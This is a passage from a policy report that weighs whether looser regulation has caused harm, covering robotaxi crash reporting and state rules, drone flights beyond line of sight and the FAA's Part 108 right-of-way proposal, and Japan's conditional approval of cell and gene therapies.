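| Blocking emergency vehicles | Videos and complaints from city officials | NHTSA told firms to fix the problem |

The public, the police and schools reported most of these problems. The federal order requires firms to report crashes, so it does not cover a car that passes a school bus or enters a closed lane without hitting anything. The details became public because firms must separately notify NHTSA of safety defects. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes recall documents that list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. Waymo issued the other recall on the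 same day as this one, for cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

Crash reporting does work when a car hits someone. After a Waymo struck a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries, the NTSB opened an investigation.

Recalls have not always solved the problem. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026) reported the June recall, and WFTV's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 self-driving vehicles over a software issue* (2026) reported that it was the company's fourth in 28 months. Five months later, in November, cars were again driving into construction zones, and Waymo responded by keeping its cars off freeways until it trusts them there.

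California's DMV had acted first, barring Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, two days after the last incidents. The department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and repeated incursions despite earlier corrective steps (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The order applied only in California, but Waymo stopped freeway trips everywhere, including in Phoenix, Austin and Miami (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), so California's permit system also protected road workers in states with looser rules.

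These failures are consistent with the crash studies, which cover surface streets up to mid-2026 and count collisions. A car that speeds through a work zone doesn't add to the harm rate unless it hits someone.

### What lighter federal reporting does to the record

Firms stopped reporting some minor crashes in which another vehicle hits the automated one in June 2025, so raw totals from before and after that change are not comparable. Researchers can still compare a firm's crashes with an injury or an inflated airbag across the two periods, because firms must still report those.

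The new threshold also creates a subtler bias. Researchers sometimes measure how well a car drives by comparing how often it hits others with how often others hit it. Dropping minor crashes in which others hit the car would raise this ratio for driverless cars even if nobody drove differently. Jang avoids this problem by counting only rear-end crashes above a minimum severity. In those crashes, driverless cars hit others about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit, compared with 100 for human drivers.

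The change in reporting rules probably helps comparisons with human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that the old rules made firms log trivial events, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. The larger gaps are in data that NHTSA never required. Teoh and colleagues want firms to report monthly mileage for each location, and want NHTSA to stop them from redacting entire crash descriptions.

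Better crash descriptions would also help, since the companies write their own. In 26 crashes, coded data on where the vehicles touched showed that the driverless car was the striking vehicle. When Jang gave an AI model the companies' written accounts of the same crashes, it identified the driverless car as the striking vehicle in only 7.

### Lawsuits and new state laws

Lawsuits can bring out facts that regulators miss. In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in which a car using its older Autopilot system killed Naibel Benavides. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million. Tesla blamed the driver, who had been reaching for his phone. During the case, an expert working for the victims recovered crash data from the car that Tesla had said it could not find.

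But the verdict came six years after the crash, and most cases end without one. Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death, and prosecutors later decided that the company was not criminally liable. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. Cruise reportedly paid the woman it dragged between $8 million and $12 million. By July 2026, Tesla had settled another suit over a deadly crash involving Full Self-Driving, according to a headline in Claims Journal. Settlements pay victims and give firms a reason to be careful, but they usually keep the evidence private. Lawsuits also do little about near misses, because nobody has an injury to sue over.

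Several states have moved closer to California's approach. Since late May 2026, Texas has required driverless operators to hold a state authorisation, which it can suspend or revoke, and to have a camera in their vehicles, according to ABC13's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Texans can also file complaints online. Local data remain limited. In early June, Austin's public dashboard showed one collision in 2026, while federal reports list 17 crashes involving Tesla's robotaxis alone in the nine months to March.

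Virginia had not passed a law on self-driving cars by August 2026. *Virginia Moves Toward Regulating Self-Driving Vehicles Amid Safety and Liability Concerns* (Cline, 2026) reports that advisers to a state working group recommended issuing permits in several stages, with safety checks before and during operation. One legislator in the group also wanted to stop localities from setting their own rules, so Virginia may tighten state control while taking power away from its cities.

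California has added some rules and relaxed others. Since July 2026, its police have been able to issue notices to companies whose driverless cars break traffic laws. In August, the Teamsters union, which represents truck drivers, sued the state's DMV over new regulations on autonomous vehicles (Jenkins, 2026, *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*). San Francisco's mayor, who had promoted Waymo as good for the city's economy, backed a federal bill to control robotaxis after they caused traffic jams on 4 July and stalled in a power cut (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*).

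### More harm, or only an earlier start?

Arizona's loose rules did let Waymo start earlier. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and in San Francisco in 2022. But it drove only about 400,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 2021 combined. If its cars had been as much safer than human drivers as they are there now, they would have prevented about half of one injury crash over that distance. The experience may have made its later cars safer, but nobody can measure by how much. The harm to weigh against that gain is Herzberg's death, which Arizona's lack of oversight helped to cause.

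The head start did not last either. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 150 million driverless miles in California, more than in the other three states combined. California's permit and crash-reporting requirements evidently did not keep the company away, although the state's large market and Waymo's home base there drew it.

There is little evidence that looser state rules raised the overall rate of harm, and somewhat more evidence that they brought driverless cars sooner. Crash rates differ most clearly between companies. Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers whether state rules are loose or strict, Cruise's cars probably crashed more often than human drivers under California's rules, and Tesla's robotaxis have driven too little to judge.

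One reason to keep permits is that they let a state tell careful companies from careless ones and stop the careless ones quickly. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill before Congress that would prevent states from banning driverless vehicles, could weaken this power. Whether an order like California's freeway restriction would survive the act depends on how courts read the word "ban".

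## What has drone deregulation changed, and has it made flying less safe?

Aviation regulators in most countries require drone pilots to keep their aircraft in sight. Under this rule, a delivery firm needs a pilot close to every customer, and an electricity company needs one to travel along each power line it inspects. Flight beyond the pilot's visual line of sight (BVLOS) lets one person supervise long trips from a distant control room. The industry wants permission for BVLOS flights more than any other, because without it most drone services cost too much to run.

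Keeping the drone in sight protects people in crewed aircraft and people on the ground. Helicopters, crop dusters and gliders often share the airspace below 500 feet with drones, and a drone pilot who can see them can move out of their way. A pilot who can see the drone can also keep it away from crowds. In November 2017 a drone scattering sweets over an event in Ogaki, Japan, fell and injured six people.

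Flying drones beyond the operator's visual line of sight (BVLOS) can also prevent harm. Crews sometimes die inspecting power lines by helicopter or spraying crops at low level. Using a drone instead takes the crew out of the air and means one fewer crewed aircraft flying low. *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how drones found survivors and damaged roads after Hurricane Helene in 2024, and how the rule requiring operators to keep drones in sight prevented many of the longer flights that would have helped most.

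### America's plan for routine flights

Since 2016 American businesses have been able to fly drones lighter than 55 pounds without individual approval, as long as the pilot can see them. To fly beyond the pilot's sight, an operator needs a waiver from the FAA, the aviation safety regulator, and must explain how the drone will detect and avoid other aircraft. *Transforming Aviation* (2026), by Congress's audit office, GAO, counts more than 1,000 such waivers by December 2025. AUVSI, the drone industry's trade association, complains in *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations* that relying on separate permissions limits the scale of any service.

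The FAA's proposed replacement, Part 108, would let a company that meets set standards fly BVLOS routinely. The drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds and would fly no higher than 400 feet, according to the trade blog DroneXL. Individual pilots would no longer need an FAA certificate, because the company would train its staff and be responsible for them. Requirements would become stricter as population density increases, in five categories. Flights over large open-air gatherings would remain illegal, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*.

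Part 108 would relax the rules for some operators but abolish the existing BVLOS waivers. According to DroneXL, the training company Pilot Institute warns that small firms whose pilots steer by hand could lose permissions they have used safely for years. The proposal favours highly automated fleets, which large delivery companies can afford.

President Trump made the competitiveness argument for the rule in a June 2025 executive order, *Unleashing American Drone Dominance* (2025). Its stated aim was "continued American leadership" in developing, selling and exporting drones. The order set deadlines in addition to those Congress had imposed in 2024.

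| Step | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed rule, set by Congress | 16 September 2024 | Published 7 August 2025 |
| Proposed rule, set by the president | 6 July 2025 | Published 7 August 2025 |
| Final rule, set by the president | 1 February 2026 | Missed |
| Final rule, set by Congress | 7 December 2026 | Still under review on 3 December |

The order may have hurried the proposal, which appeared two months later, but the FAA had been working on it since 2021. The FAA then missed the president's deadline for a final rule. On 28 January 2026, four days before that deadline, it reopened the proposal for another two weeks of public comments. On 10 July it sent a final version to the White House office that reviews major regulations, where it was still waiting on 3 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The government had not published that version,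 so outsiders could not tell whether it kept the clause that had caused most of the delay.

### Who must give way

American drones must now give way to every other aircraft. The FAA proposed to reverse this for some encounters. Under FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), the notice that reopened comments, a Part 108 drone would have the right of way over a crewed aircraft unless the crewed aircraft was:

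- broadcasting its position, either by ADS-B Out, a device that transmits an aircraft's location, height and speed, or by an approved alternative;
- in the controlled airspace around the busier airports, known as Class B and Class C;
- taking off or landing at an airport or heliport;
- over the most densely populated category of land.

| Encounter | Who gives way now | Who would under the proposal |
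|---|---|---|
| Crop duster over farmland, not broadcasting | Drone | Crop duster |
| Crop duster over farmland, broadcasting | Drone | Drone |
| Glider landing at an airport, not broadcasting | Drone | Drone |
| Helicopter close to a power line, broadcasting | Drone | Helicopter, as pilots' groups read the proposal |

The FAA had a practical reason for this. A drone can carry a cheap receiver that picks up broadcasts from a few miles away, but it needs cameras, microphones or ground radar to find an aircraft that isn't broadcasting. GAO's interviewees said that cameras confuse aircraft with birds, microphones pick up wind and traffic, and some radars have a short range and are hard to move. Extra sensors also add weight, which makes the drone more dangerous if it hits something.

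The FAA could close this gap by making drones detect every aircraft, making all low-flying aircraft broadcast their position, or making aircraft that don't broadcast keep clear of drones. It considered requiring broadcasts below 500 feet but dropped the idea because of the cost to pilots. Its proposal would make aircraft that don't broadcast keep clear across most of the country, and would require drones to detect them only in Class B and C airspace and over the most densely populated areas.

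The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), which has 300,000 members, objected that pilots cannot yield to drones they cannot see. AOPA (2025) cites a 2017 Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University study that modelled crewed aircraft flying at 60 to 160 knots near airports. The pilot's chance of spotting a small drone was far below 50% in every case, and well below 10% for the kind of drone hobbyists fly. The FAA has long estimated that a pilot needs about 12.5 seconds to notice another aircraft, recognise the danger and turn. A plane flying at 100 knots covers about 640 metres in that time, and most small drones cannot be seen from that far away.

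This objection is strong because the clause would shift responsibility for avoiding collisions without making anyone much better at avoiding them. If pilots see a small drone one time in ten, requiring them to give way can prevent at most one in ten of the collisions that the drone does not avoid on its own.

The clause could also affect who pays after a crash. A drone operator could cite the pilot's failure to yield as evidence of carelessness, and the pilot or his family might recover less in damages. At present, a failure to yield would usually count against the drone operator.

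The FAA responded that pilots could keep their priority by carrying a cheap portable transmitter. At least 17,000 American aircraft have no electrical system and cannot run ordinary ADS-B equipment, so they would depend on such a device. But the FAA had not finished the transmitter's specification. It had already published a standard for a simpler beacon, but GAO found that no manufacturer had produced one, partly because of the cost. AOPA wanted the FAA to subsidise the new devices and to wait until pilots could buy them.

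### Why the competitiveness case did not settle it

The evidence that American rules held back American companies is stronger for drone services than for most other technologies. Zipline, a Californian company, began commercial deliveries in Rwanda in 2016, and Google's sister company Wing opened an early service in Australia. These launches abroad fit the competitiveness argument, although Rwanda's poor roads also made drone deliveries more valuable there.

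The FAA was also becoming more flexible without a new rule. *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* reports that BVLOS approvals rose from 1,229 in 2020 to nearly 27,000 in 2023. The increase weakens the claim that drone operations couldn't grow under the old system, but it doesn't refute the complaint about cost, since firms still had to seek permission repeatedly.

The president's order also aimed to build up American drone manufacturing, but the sight rule is only a small part of why that industry is weak. DJI, a Chinese company, came to dominate the market with small camera drones that people mostly fly within sight. American manufacturers could sell such drones under the same rules and still lost to DJI.

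Opponents of the right-of-way change did not dispute the economic case. General Aviation News (2025) quotes officials of the Experimental Aircraft Association, whose members build and fly small planes, saying that the economic benefits of BVLOS "are simply too great for policymakers to ignore". AOPA attached a joint statement in which crewed-aviation groups accepted the goal of American "drone dominance" but asked for drones to detect every aircraft in all airspace.

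The competitiveness argument could not resolve the pilots' objections because both sides were American. It supports letting drones fly further, but it does not justify making crop dusters pay for the change instead of delivery companies. AOPA could point to its industry's 1.3 million jobs, and pilots' associations had experience in Washington, where they had helped to win the 1994 liability shield for makers of older aircraft. More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the proposal discussed the right of way.

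Some drone manufacturers also objected, telling the FAA that even its limited requirement to detect silent aircraft was unrealistic. CSIS, which supports Part 108, found a different flaw. The FAA tied collision protection to population density, which measures how many people a falling drone might hit, not how many aircraft are nearby. Crop dusters work over almost empty land, where the proposal gives their pilots the least protection. CSIS recommends requiring drones to detect silent aircraft wherever they are likely to encounter one. That would cost operators more on some rural routes but would address most of the pilots' objection.

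Writing for the helicopter industry in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, Harrison (2026) says the central question is whether the final rule keeps existing airspace users as safe as they are now. The pressure to lead other countries gave the FAA a reason to hurry, but the transmitter was still missing and there was still no cheap sensor.

### Japan allowed flights over towns, but few followed

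Japan changed its law earlier, on 5 December 2022, when an amended Civil Aeronautics Act permitted Level 4 drone flights, which go out of the pilot's sight over populated areas without helpers on the ground. Until then, drones could fly out of sight without helpers only where nobody was below.

The amendment replaced a ban with strict conditions. The aircraft needs the highest class of safety certification, the pilot needs the highest class of a new national licence, and the transport ministry must approve the operation. Operators must report deaths, injuries, property damage, collisions with aircraft, and serious incidents such as near misses and loss of control. Accident reports were voluntary before the change.

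Competitiveness was one of several reasons for deregulation. The government had promised an "industrial revolution in the sky" and wanted Japanese firms to take part, but it mainly described deliveries to islands and mountain villages that were losing shops and drivers, a need that would exist without foreign competition.

Japan Post made the first Level 4 delivery in March 2023 in Okutama, a mountain town in western Tokyo, using a drone made by the Japanese company ACSL. The airline group ANA ran a trial on the Okinawan island of Kumejima that November. There were only a handful of publicly reported Level 4 projects in the first two years, mostly short trials, although the government's roadmap had expected such flights to begin in remote places and spread to denser ones. For most of that time, ACSL's drone was the only model with the necessary certificate.

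The conditions seem to have been the main obstacle, because operators responded to a smaller change. In December 2023 the ministry created "Level 3.5", which lets a licensed and insured pilot fly a drone across roads and railways in thinly populated areas without posting observers or signs at each crossing, as long as the pilot first checks by camera that nobody is below. A delivery company began using it within days in Kamishihoro, a rural town in Hokkaido. Japan's experience suggests that lifting a ban does little for an industry if the new approval costs more than the flights can earn. However, the conditions for that approval may also be why the public faced so little additional risk.

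### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Civil Aviation Authority approves drone flights beyond the pilot's visual line of sight operator by operator. Ministers want such flights to be routine by 2027, citing economic growth and uses such as carrying blood samples between hospitals. In 2025 the authority adopted a standard method for assessing the risks, which makes decisions more predictable without obviously lowering what firms must prove. It has also made approval easier for flights close to buildings, railways and power lines, where crewed aircraft rarely fly. Britain has tightened other rules. Since January 2026, people must pass a theory test to fly outdoors with drones as light as 100 grams, down from 250.

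The EU replaced its members' separate drone rules with common ones at the end of 2020. Operators who fly drones beyond visual line of sight normally need a national authority's approval based on a risk assessment, though some short flights over controlled ground need only a declaration. The Commission's 2022 drone strategy projected an industry worth €14.5 billion with 145,000 jobs by 2030. Common rules help firms of every nationality that sell across the Union, so they are only partly a competitiveness measure.

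The EU also deals differently with aircraft that don't broadcast their position. Member states may designate areas called U-space, where drones must use digital traffic services and crewed aircraft not under air traffic control must make their position known electronically. This puts some of the burden on pilots, but only in those areas, and a drone never gains priority over a crewed aircraft just because that aircraft isn't broadcasting. The drawback is slow growth, since member states have designated few such areas.

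### When the same argument keeps drones out

The executive order that called for easier flying also told federal agencies to prefer American drones and directed the Commerce Department to secure the supply chain against foreign control. Congress had already barred the armed forces, and later other federal agencies, from buying most Chinese drones. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which approves radio equipment, stopped approving new foreign-made drone models and key components. Americans could still use the drones they owned and buy models the commission had already approved.

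Part 108 would add another barrier by accepting only drones from the United States or from countries with a suitable bilateral agreement. Critics quoted by CSIS call this a backdoor ban on DJI. Without such a limit, Chinese manufacturers might benefit soonest from looser flight rules, because they already make cheap and capable drones.

The official reason for these restrictions is security, including the fear that Chinese drones could send data to China or be disabled from abroad. That concern is reasonable, but a desire to protect American manufacturers better explains why the restrictions initially covered drones from allied countries too.

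The restrictions are meant to protect the country, but they could also make collisions slightly more likely. Since 2020 DJI has fitted many of its models with receivers that warn the pilot of nearby aircraft broadcasting their position. Farmers and police forces may keep ageing drones because they cannot buy replacements, or switch to models without these receivers. No published data yet show whether the restrictions have had this effect.

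### What the accident records can show

The effect of Part 108 on safety is still unknown because the rule is not yet in force. Records from the existing system show what kinds of accidents occur, and also that any change in safety would be hard to measure.

| Record | Harm or near miss | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| US accident investigators, since 2006 | 37 drone investigations, 5 of them mid-air collisions with crewed aircraft | Unknown |
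| FAA's BEYOND trials, 2020–2024 | Reports of anomalies, not designed for statistics | 48,383 BVLOS flights |
| Japan's transport ministry | Compulsory accident reports since December 2022 | No flight total in the accident list |
| UK Airprox Board | 125 reported drone near misses in 2018, up from 93 in 2017 | Unknown |

The NTSB has counted only five collisions in nearly two decades, though it does not examine every drone accident. In September 2017, a hobbyist's drone hit an Army helicopter near Staten Island while the hobbyist was about 2.5 miles away and could not see either aircraft. The helicopter landed safely. In January 2025, a drone damaged the wing of a plane fighting fires in Los Angeles after the drone's operator lost sight of it. Both operators had broken the rules. These cases show that flying a drone out of sight is dangerous when the operator has no other way to detect aircraft,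 but they don't show how safe it would be for an approved company with detection equipment.

The FAA's trial flights come closest to that. Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data* reports 48,383 BVLOS flights. Even if none had ended in a collision, the rare-harm formula would rule out only collision rates above about one in 16,000 flights. At a million flights a year, a rate just below that would mean about 60 collisions.

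The true limit is weaker, because the government's audit found that only a small percentage of the BVLOS flights had no human observers. If the share was one in ten, the flights could rule out only rates above one in 1,600. The audit also criticised the lack of variety among participants and missions. The FAA describes the programme's anomaly reports as "not statistical in nature".

Records of minor accidents would show sooner whether flying has become less safe, as they do for cars, but the drone records are incomplete. Operators must report an accident only if it causes serious injury, loss of consciousness or more than $500 of damage to other people's property, according to the FAA's *UAS Flight Anomaly Report*. They need not report a drone that falls into an empty field and destroys only itself. In October 2025 two Amazon delivery drones, each weighing more than 50 pounds, hit the same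 crane in Tolleson, Arizona, within minutes of each other. Nobody was hurt, although debris fell into two car parks. AOPA argued that two crashes in a row pointed to a fault in the system. One incident cannot establish an accident rate, but it shows that a fleet running the same software can repeat a mistake before anyone intervenes.

Near-miss figures are more plentiful but harder to interpret. The UK Airprox Board examines cases in which a pilot or controller thought that two aircraft had come dangerously close. Reports involving drones rose by about a third in 2018, but a pilot who briefly glimpses a small object may mistake a balloon or a bird for a drone, and the board seldom has a recording to check. More publicity can also lead to more reports. Most of the reported drones were flying where the rules already forbade them, so the count is weak evidence about the safety of approved flights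 beyond the operator's line of sight. Drone sightings at American airports, which exceed 100 a month, are hard to interpret for the same reasons.

Japan's new reporting duty took effect the day Level 4 flights became legal, so a rise in reports after December 2022 would not show that flying had become more dangerous. Many reports concern small mishaps unrelated to Level 4 flights, such as crop-spraying drones hitting power lines. If 100 Level 4 flights took place without an accident, that would rule out only accident rates above about 3% per flight.

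If Part 108 takes effect, the number of drone flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) could grow much faster than the data on their safety improve. The 2025 proposal included reporting duties so that the FAA could monitor safety. The FAA could use those reports to calculate a rate of harm if companies had to report their flights and near misses as well as their crashes, and if the agency recorded which of the aircraft the drones encountered were not broadcasting their positions.

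## Did Japan's early approval of cell and gene therapies harm patients?

Since November 2014, Japan has let companies sell some cell and gene therapies before showing that they work. A cell therapy puts living cells into a patient, and a gene therapy delivers genetic material that changes what the patient's own cells produce. Unlike America's drone rule, the scheme has run long enough to produce results. The health ministry refused full approval to one of the first four products, the maker of another gave up, a third won full approval in November 2026, and the fourth is still on sale while its maker gathers evidence.

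### Why Japan relaxed the rule

In 2006, Shinya Yamanaka's group at Kyoto University turned ordinary mouse cells into induced pluripotent stem (iPS) cells, which can develop into almost any tissue. Yamanaka won a Nobel Prize for this work in 2012, and parliament passed the laws behind the early approval scheme in 2013. *Japan's Conditional/Time‐Limited Early Approval System in Regenerative Medicine* (Hakariya, Ozaki and colleagues, 2025) attributes the scheme to the government's economic growth policy, which aimed to make Japan the world leader in regenerative medicine. Competitiveness was therefore a leading reason for the scheme, although the ministry also argued that seriously ill patients could not wait for large trials.

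The evidence is mixed on whether ordinary approval was holding back cell and gene therapies in Japan. The country had approved only two before the early-approval scheme began. But 14 of the 19 it approved over the next ten years went through ordinary approval, five of them cancer treatments developed mainly abroad.

An ordinary approval requires a company to show that its product works. MHLW's *Guidance for Conditional and Time-Limited Approval for Regenerative Medical Products* (2024), issued by the health ministry, sets out the easier test:

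- the product varies from batch to batch or patient to patient, as living cells do;
- clinical data allow the regulator to predict a benefit;
- its side effects are not so bad that they outweigh that benefit.

The guidance describes the standard for early approval as confirming safety and predicting efficacy. This approval lasts up to seven years, during which the company must collect more data and apply again. Public health insurance covers most of the price in the meantime, and patients pay a share.

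### How the first four products turned out

| Product and use | Evidence at approval | Price | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| HeartSheet (2015), heart failure | 7 patients, no control group; heart function unchanged in 5 and worse in 2 | ¥14.8 million per treatment | Refused in July 2024 |
| Stemirac (2018), spinal cord injury | 13 patients, no control group; 12 improved by at least one grade | ¥15 million per dose | Full approval in November 2026 |
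| Collategene (2019), leg ulcers from blocked arteries | Small randomised trial; ulcers improved in 11 of 11 treated patients and 2 of 5 on placebo | About ¥600,000 per vial | Lapsed in June 2024 |
| Delytact (2021), brain cancer | 19 patients, no control group; 12 of the first 13 were alive after a year | About ¥1.4 million per vial | Decision due by June 2028 |

For HeartSheet, a surgeon took muscle from the patient's thigh, and the manufacturer, Terumo, grew cells from it. The hospital formed the cells into sheets, and a surgeon opened the patient's chest to lay five of them on the heart. The seven-patient trial gave little reason to expect a benefit. Because it had no control group, nobody could check whether the patients' hearts would have got worse without the treatment, as supporters could argue.

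Terumo had five years to compare 60 treated patients with 120 untreated ones. *Review Mechanisms for Advanced Medical Therapies in Japan and Thailand* reports that the company had recruited fewer than ten patients halfway through, and the ministry gave it three more years. MHLW's *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2024) contains the final comparison.

| | HeartSheet | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
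| Patients compared | 49 | 102 |
| Average age | 61 | 71 |
| Died of any cause | 20% | 28% |
| Heart function improved by at least 5% within six months, after adjustment | 8% | 17% |

The raw death rate was lower among patients treated with HeartSheet, but they were ten years younger than the untreated patients. After adjustment for age and other differences, treated patients died of heart-related causes at 1.9 times the rate of untreated patients. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.8 to 4.4, so the treatment could have slightly lowered the rate or more than quadrupled it. The ministry's panel rejected the product on 19 July 2024 because it had not been shown to work, and Terumo decided to stop selling it, according to *Japan Panel Says No to Full Approval of HeartSheet* in the trade publication Pharma Japan.

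Stemirac, made by Nipro, is an infusion of stem cells grown from the patient's own bone marrow. Doctors grade a spinal injury A if the patient has no feeling or movement at the lowest part of the spinal cord, and B or C if some of either remains. In the first trial, all seven patients graded B or C improved, but many such patients recover somewhat with rehabilitation alone. If 80% would have improved anyway, all seven would improve about one time in five. Five of the six patients graded A also improved, which is harder to explain without the treatment because such patients recover less often. However, Becker's Spine Review noted that the trial was not double-blinded, so hopes for the treatment could have affected the results.

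Nipro's follow-up was more demanding, comparing 27 treated patients graded A with 54 untreated ones and counting only improvements of two grades or more. It also compared 63 treated patients graded B or C with 125 others. According to a Japanese news report, *脊髄損傷の再生医療製品「ステミラック注」、本承認を部会が了承 条件・期限付き承認から初* (春夏冬, 2026), the ministry's panel backed full approval behind closed doors on 15 October, before anyone had published the results. The health minister said that some patients had become able to walk after Stemirac and rehabilitation, but only the comparison with untreated patients can show how much of that was due to the infusion. Pharma Japan reported full approval on 17 November, the first for any product in the scheme.

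Collategene, a gene therapy made by AnGes, had the best early evidence of the four, because its main trial was randomised and neither patients nor doctors knew who had received a placebo. If the therapy had no effect, a difference in ulcer results as large as the one in the trial would arise by chance about one time in 50. But the trial also included patients with pain but no ulcers, for whom the benefit was less clear, and the approval covered only ulcers. Choosing the group with the better result makes a chance finding more likely. Patients treated after approval did not do as well as those in the trial, so AnGes withdrew its application for full approval and the product left the Japanese market.

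Delytact is a modified herpes virus that kills tumour cells. Slides by an official at the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA), which reviews products for the ministry, describe its follow-up (丸山 (2026), in *再生医療等製品の市販後調査*). The maker, Daiichi Sankyo, must compare the survival of at least 310 treated patients with that of people diagnosed at the same hospitals about two years before those hospitals first used Delytact. Survival is a better measure than a doctor's rating because it doesn't depend on judgement. But other care may have improved in those two years, which would make Delytact look better than it is.

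### The first treatments made from iPS cells

On 6 March 2026 Japan gave seven-year conditional approvals to the world's first two products made from iPS cells. ReHeart, from the startup Cuorips, is a patch of heart muscle cells for severe heart failure. Yoshiki Sawa's group at Osaka University, which had tested HeartSheet, also did the research behind ReHeart. Amchepry, from Sumitomo Pharma, puts early-stage nerve cells into the brains of people with Parkinson's disease.

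ReHeart's trial had eight patients, Amchepry's had seven, and neither had a control group. 薬害オンブズパースン会議, a Japanese group that campaigns against harm from medicines, called on the ministry to revoke both approvals (*iPS 細胞製品アムシェプリ及びリハートに関する承認を取り消し、保険適用をしないこと等を求める意見書*, 2026). It points out that heart function clearly improved in only two of the eight ReHeart patients and clearly worsened in three. Medical News Today reports that the patients could exercise significantly more after a year. Both findings can be true, but people who know they have had a new heart treatment may also try harder in an exercise test.

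Among the six Amchepry patients whose response doctors could assess, four moved better after two years. Individual results ranged from 32 points better to 17 points worse on the symptom scale. JST's *Japan gives first-ever approval to regenerative medicine products using iPS cells* (2026), from Japan's public science funder, reports that the transplanted cells produced dopamine, the chemical that Parkinson's patients lack, in all six. This shows that the cells survived and worked as intended, which is a good reason to run a larger trial, but it doesn't show that patients benefit.

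The trials also provide little evidence about safety. The main worry is that leftover iPS cells could form tumours. If none of eight patients develops a tumour, the true risk could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. Nation Thailand's *Japan OKs World's 1st iPS Cell-Based Products* (2026) reports follow-up targets of 75 patients for ReHeart and 35 for Amchepry. If no tumours appeared in groups of that size, the upper limits would fall to about 4% and 8%. Tumours could also take longer than seven years to appear.

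### Is selling first a faster way to learn?

The ministry's case for the scheme is strongest for people with fatal diseases and no good treatment. The ministry argues in its guidance that cell products vary so much that they need large trials, but that rare diseases have few patients and manufacturers can make only small amounts at first. Some patients could die waiting for proof. The ministry requires monitoring of patients after approval, and a product that fails comes off the market. When researchers criticised Stemirac's approval, the head of the PMDA replied that patients came first, according to Scrip's *Another World-First As Japan OKs Spinal Injury Cell Therapy Trial*.

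Hakariya and colleagues criticise HeartSheet's original approval but accept that the regulator judged the later evidence fairly. The scheme removed two products that could not be shown to work, so conditional approval has not become permanent by default.

The claim that early approval speeds up learning is much weaker. A verdict on HeartSheet took almost nine years. Terumo had calculated that 49 patients in each group would be enough if the product cut two-year heart deaths from 25% to 5%, and it treated 49 in the main comparison. A randomised trial with the same number of treated patients could have given a fairer answer, and perhaps a quicker one. Once a treatment is on sale, few patients will join a trial that might randomly assign them to go without it.

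Early approval does not always give patients early access. Akuugo, SanBio's cell therapy for paralysis after brain injury, won conditional approval in July 2024 on better evidence than most such therapies, from a trial in which 46 patients received the cells and 15 had sham surgery. But SanBio could not ship the product until it showed that its commercial cells matched those used in the trial. In September 2026, more than two years into the seven-year conditional approval, the company still hoped to begin treating patients the following month.

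Hiroshi Kawaguchi, an orthopaedic surgeon quoted by Medical News Today, objects that the scheme shifts the cost and risk of gathering evidence from companies to patients and taxpayers. Defenders could reply that a small company may have no other way to pay for a large trial. That is a reason for public funding, but the government could get better evidence for its money by funding a randomised trial directly.

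### Elevidys and the deaths of 2025

Elevidys, developed by the American company Sarepta, treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys. The therapy uses a virus to deliver a gene for a shortened version of the muscle protein that patients lack. The FDA first approved it in June 2023 for children aged four and five who could still walk. The agency used accelerated approval, which allows a product to be sold based on a measurement expected to predict a benefit, in this case the amount of the shortened protein in muscle.

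The main trial then missed its goal. After a year, treated boys scored only 0.65 points more than untreated boys on a 34-point movement scale, a difference that chance could explain. In June 2024 Peter Marks, who ran the FDA division responsible, overruled its reviewers and extended approval to all patients aged four and over, including those who could no longer walk.

In March and June 2025, Sarepta reported that two teenage boys who could not walk had died of liver failure after treatment with its gene therapy. A third person died in a trial of another Sarepta gene therapy that used the same type of virus. Regulators had set different limits and responded differently.

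| Regulator | Decision before the deaths | Response in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Approved for all patients aged 4 and over | Asked Sarepta to stop all shipments in July, allowed them to resume for patients who can walk ten days later, and in November limited approval to those patients and added its strongest warning |
| European Union | No approval | The medicines agency recommended refusal in July because the trial had not shown a benefit for movement |
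| Japan | Conditional approval in May, after the first death, for children aged 3 to 7 who can walk | Kept the approval, which already excluded patients like the two who died |

Sarepta at first refused the FDA's request to stop shipments but agreed within days. The FDA also investigated the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil and concluded that the treatment had not caused it.

Japan's conditional approval of Elevidys was narrower than America's. PMDA's *List of Approved Regenerative Medical Products* shows that it also excludes children with antibodies against the virus that delivers the therapy. The ministry gave Chugai, which sells Elevidys in Japan, three years instead of the usual seven to prove that it works. The follow-up will compare about 100 boys treated in the main trial with about 170 untreated boys from other records. This costs little and gives an answer soon, but it lacks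 the original trial's main advantage, random assignment to treatment or placebo.

Japan could have waited to approve the treatment. The main trial had already missed its goal, so the ministry was relying on less direct signs of benefit. The two deaths show that the treatment can kill, but not how large the risk is for younger children who can walk.

### Five kinds of harm

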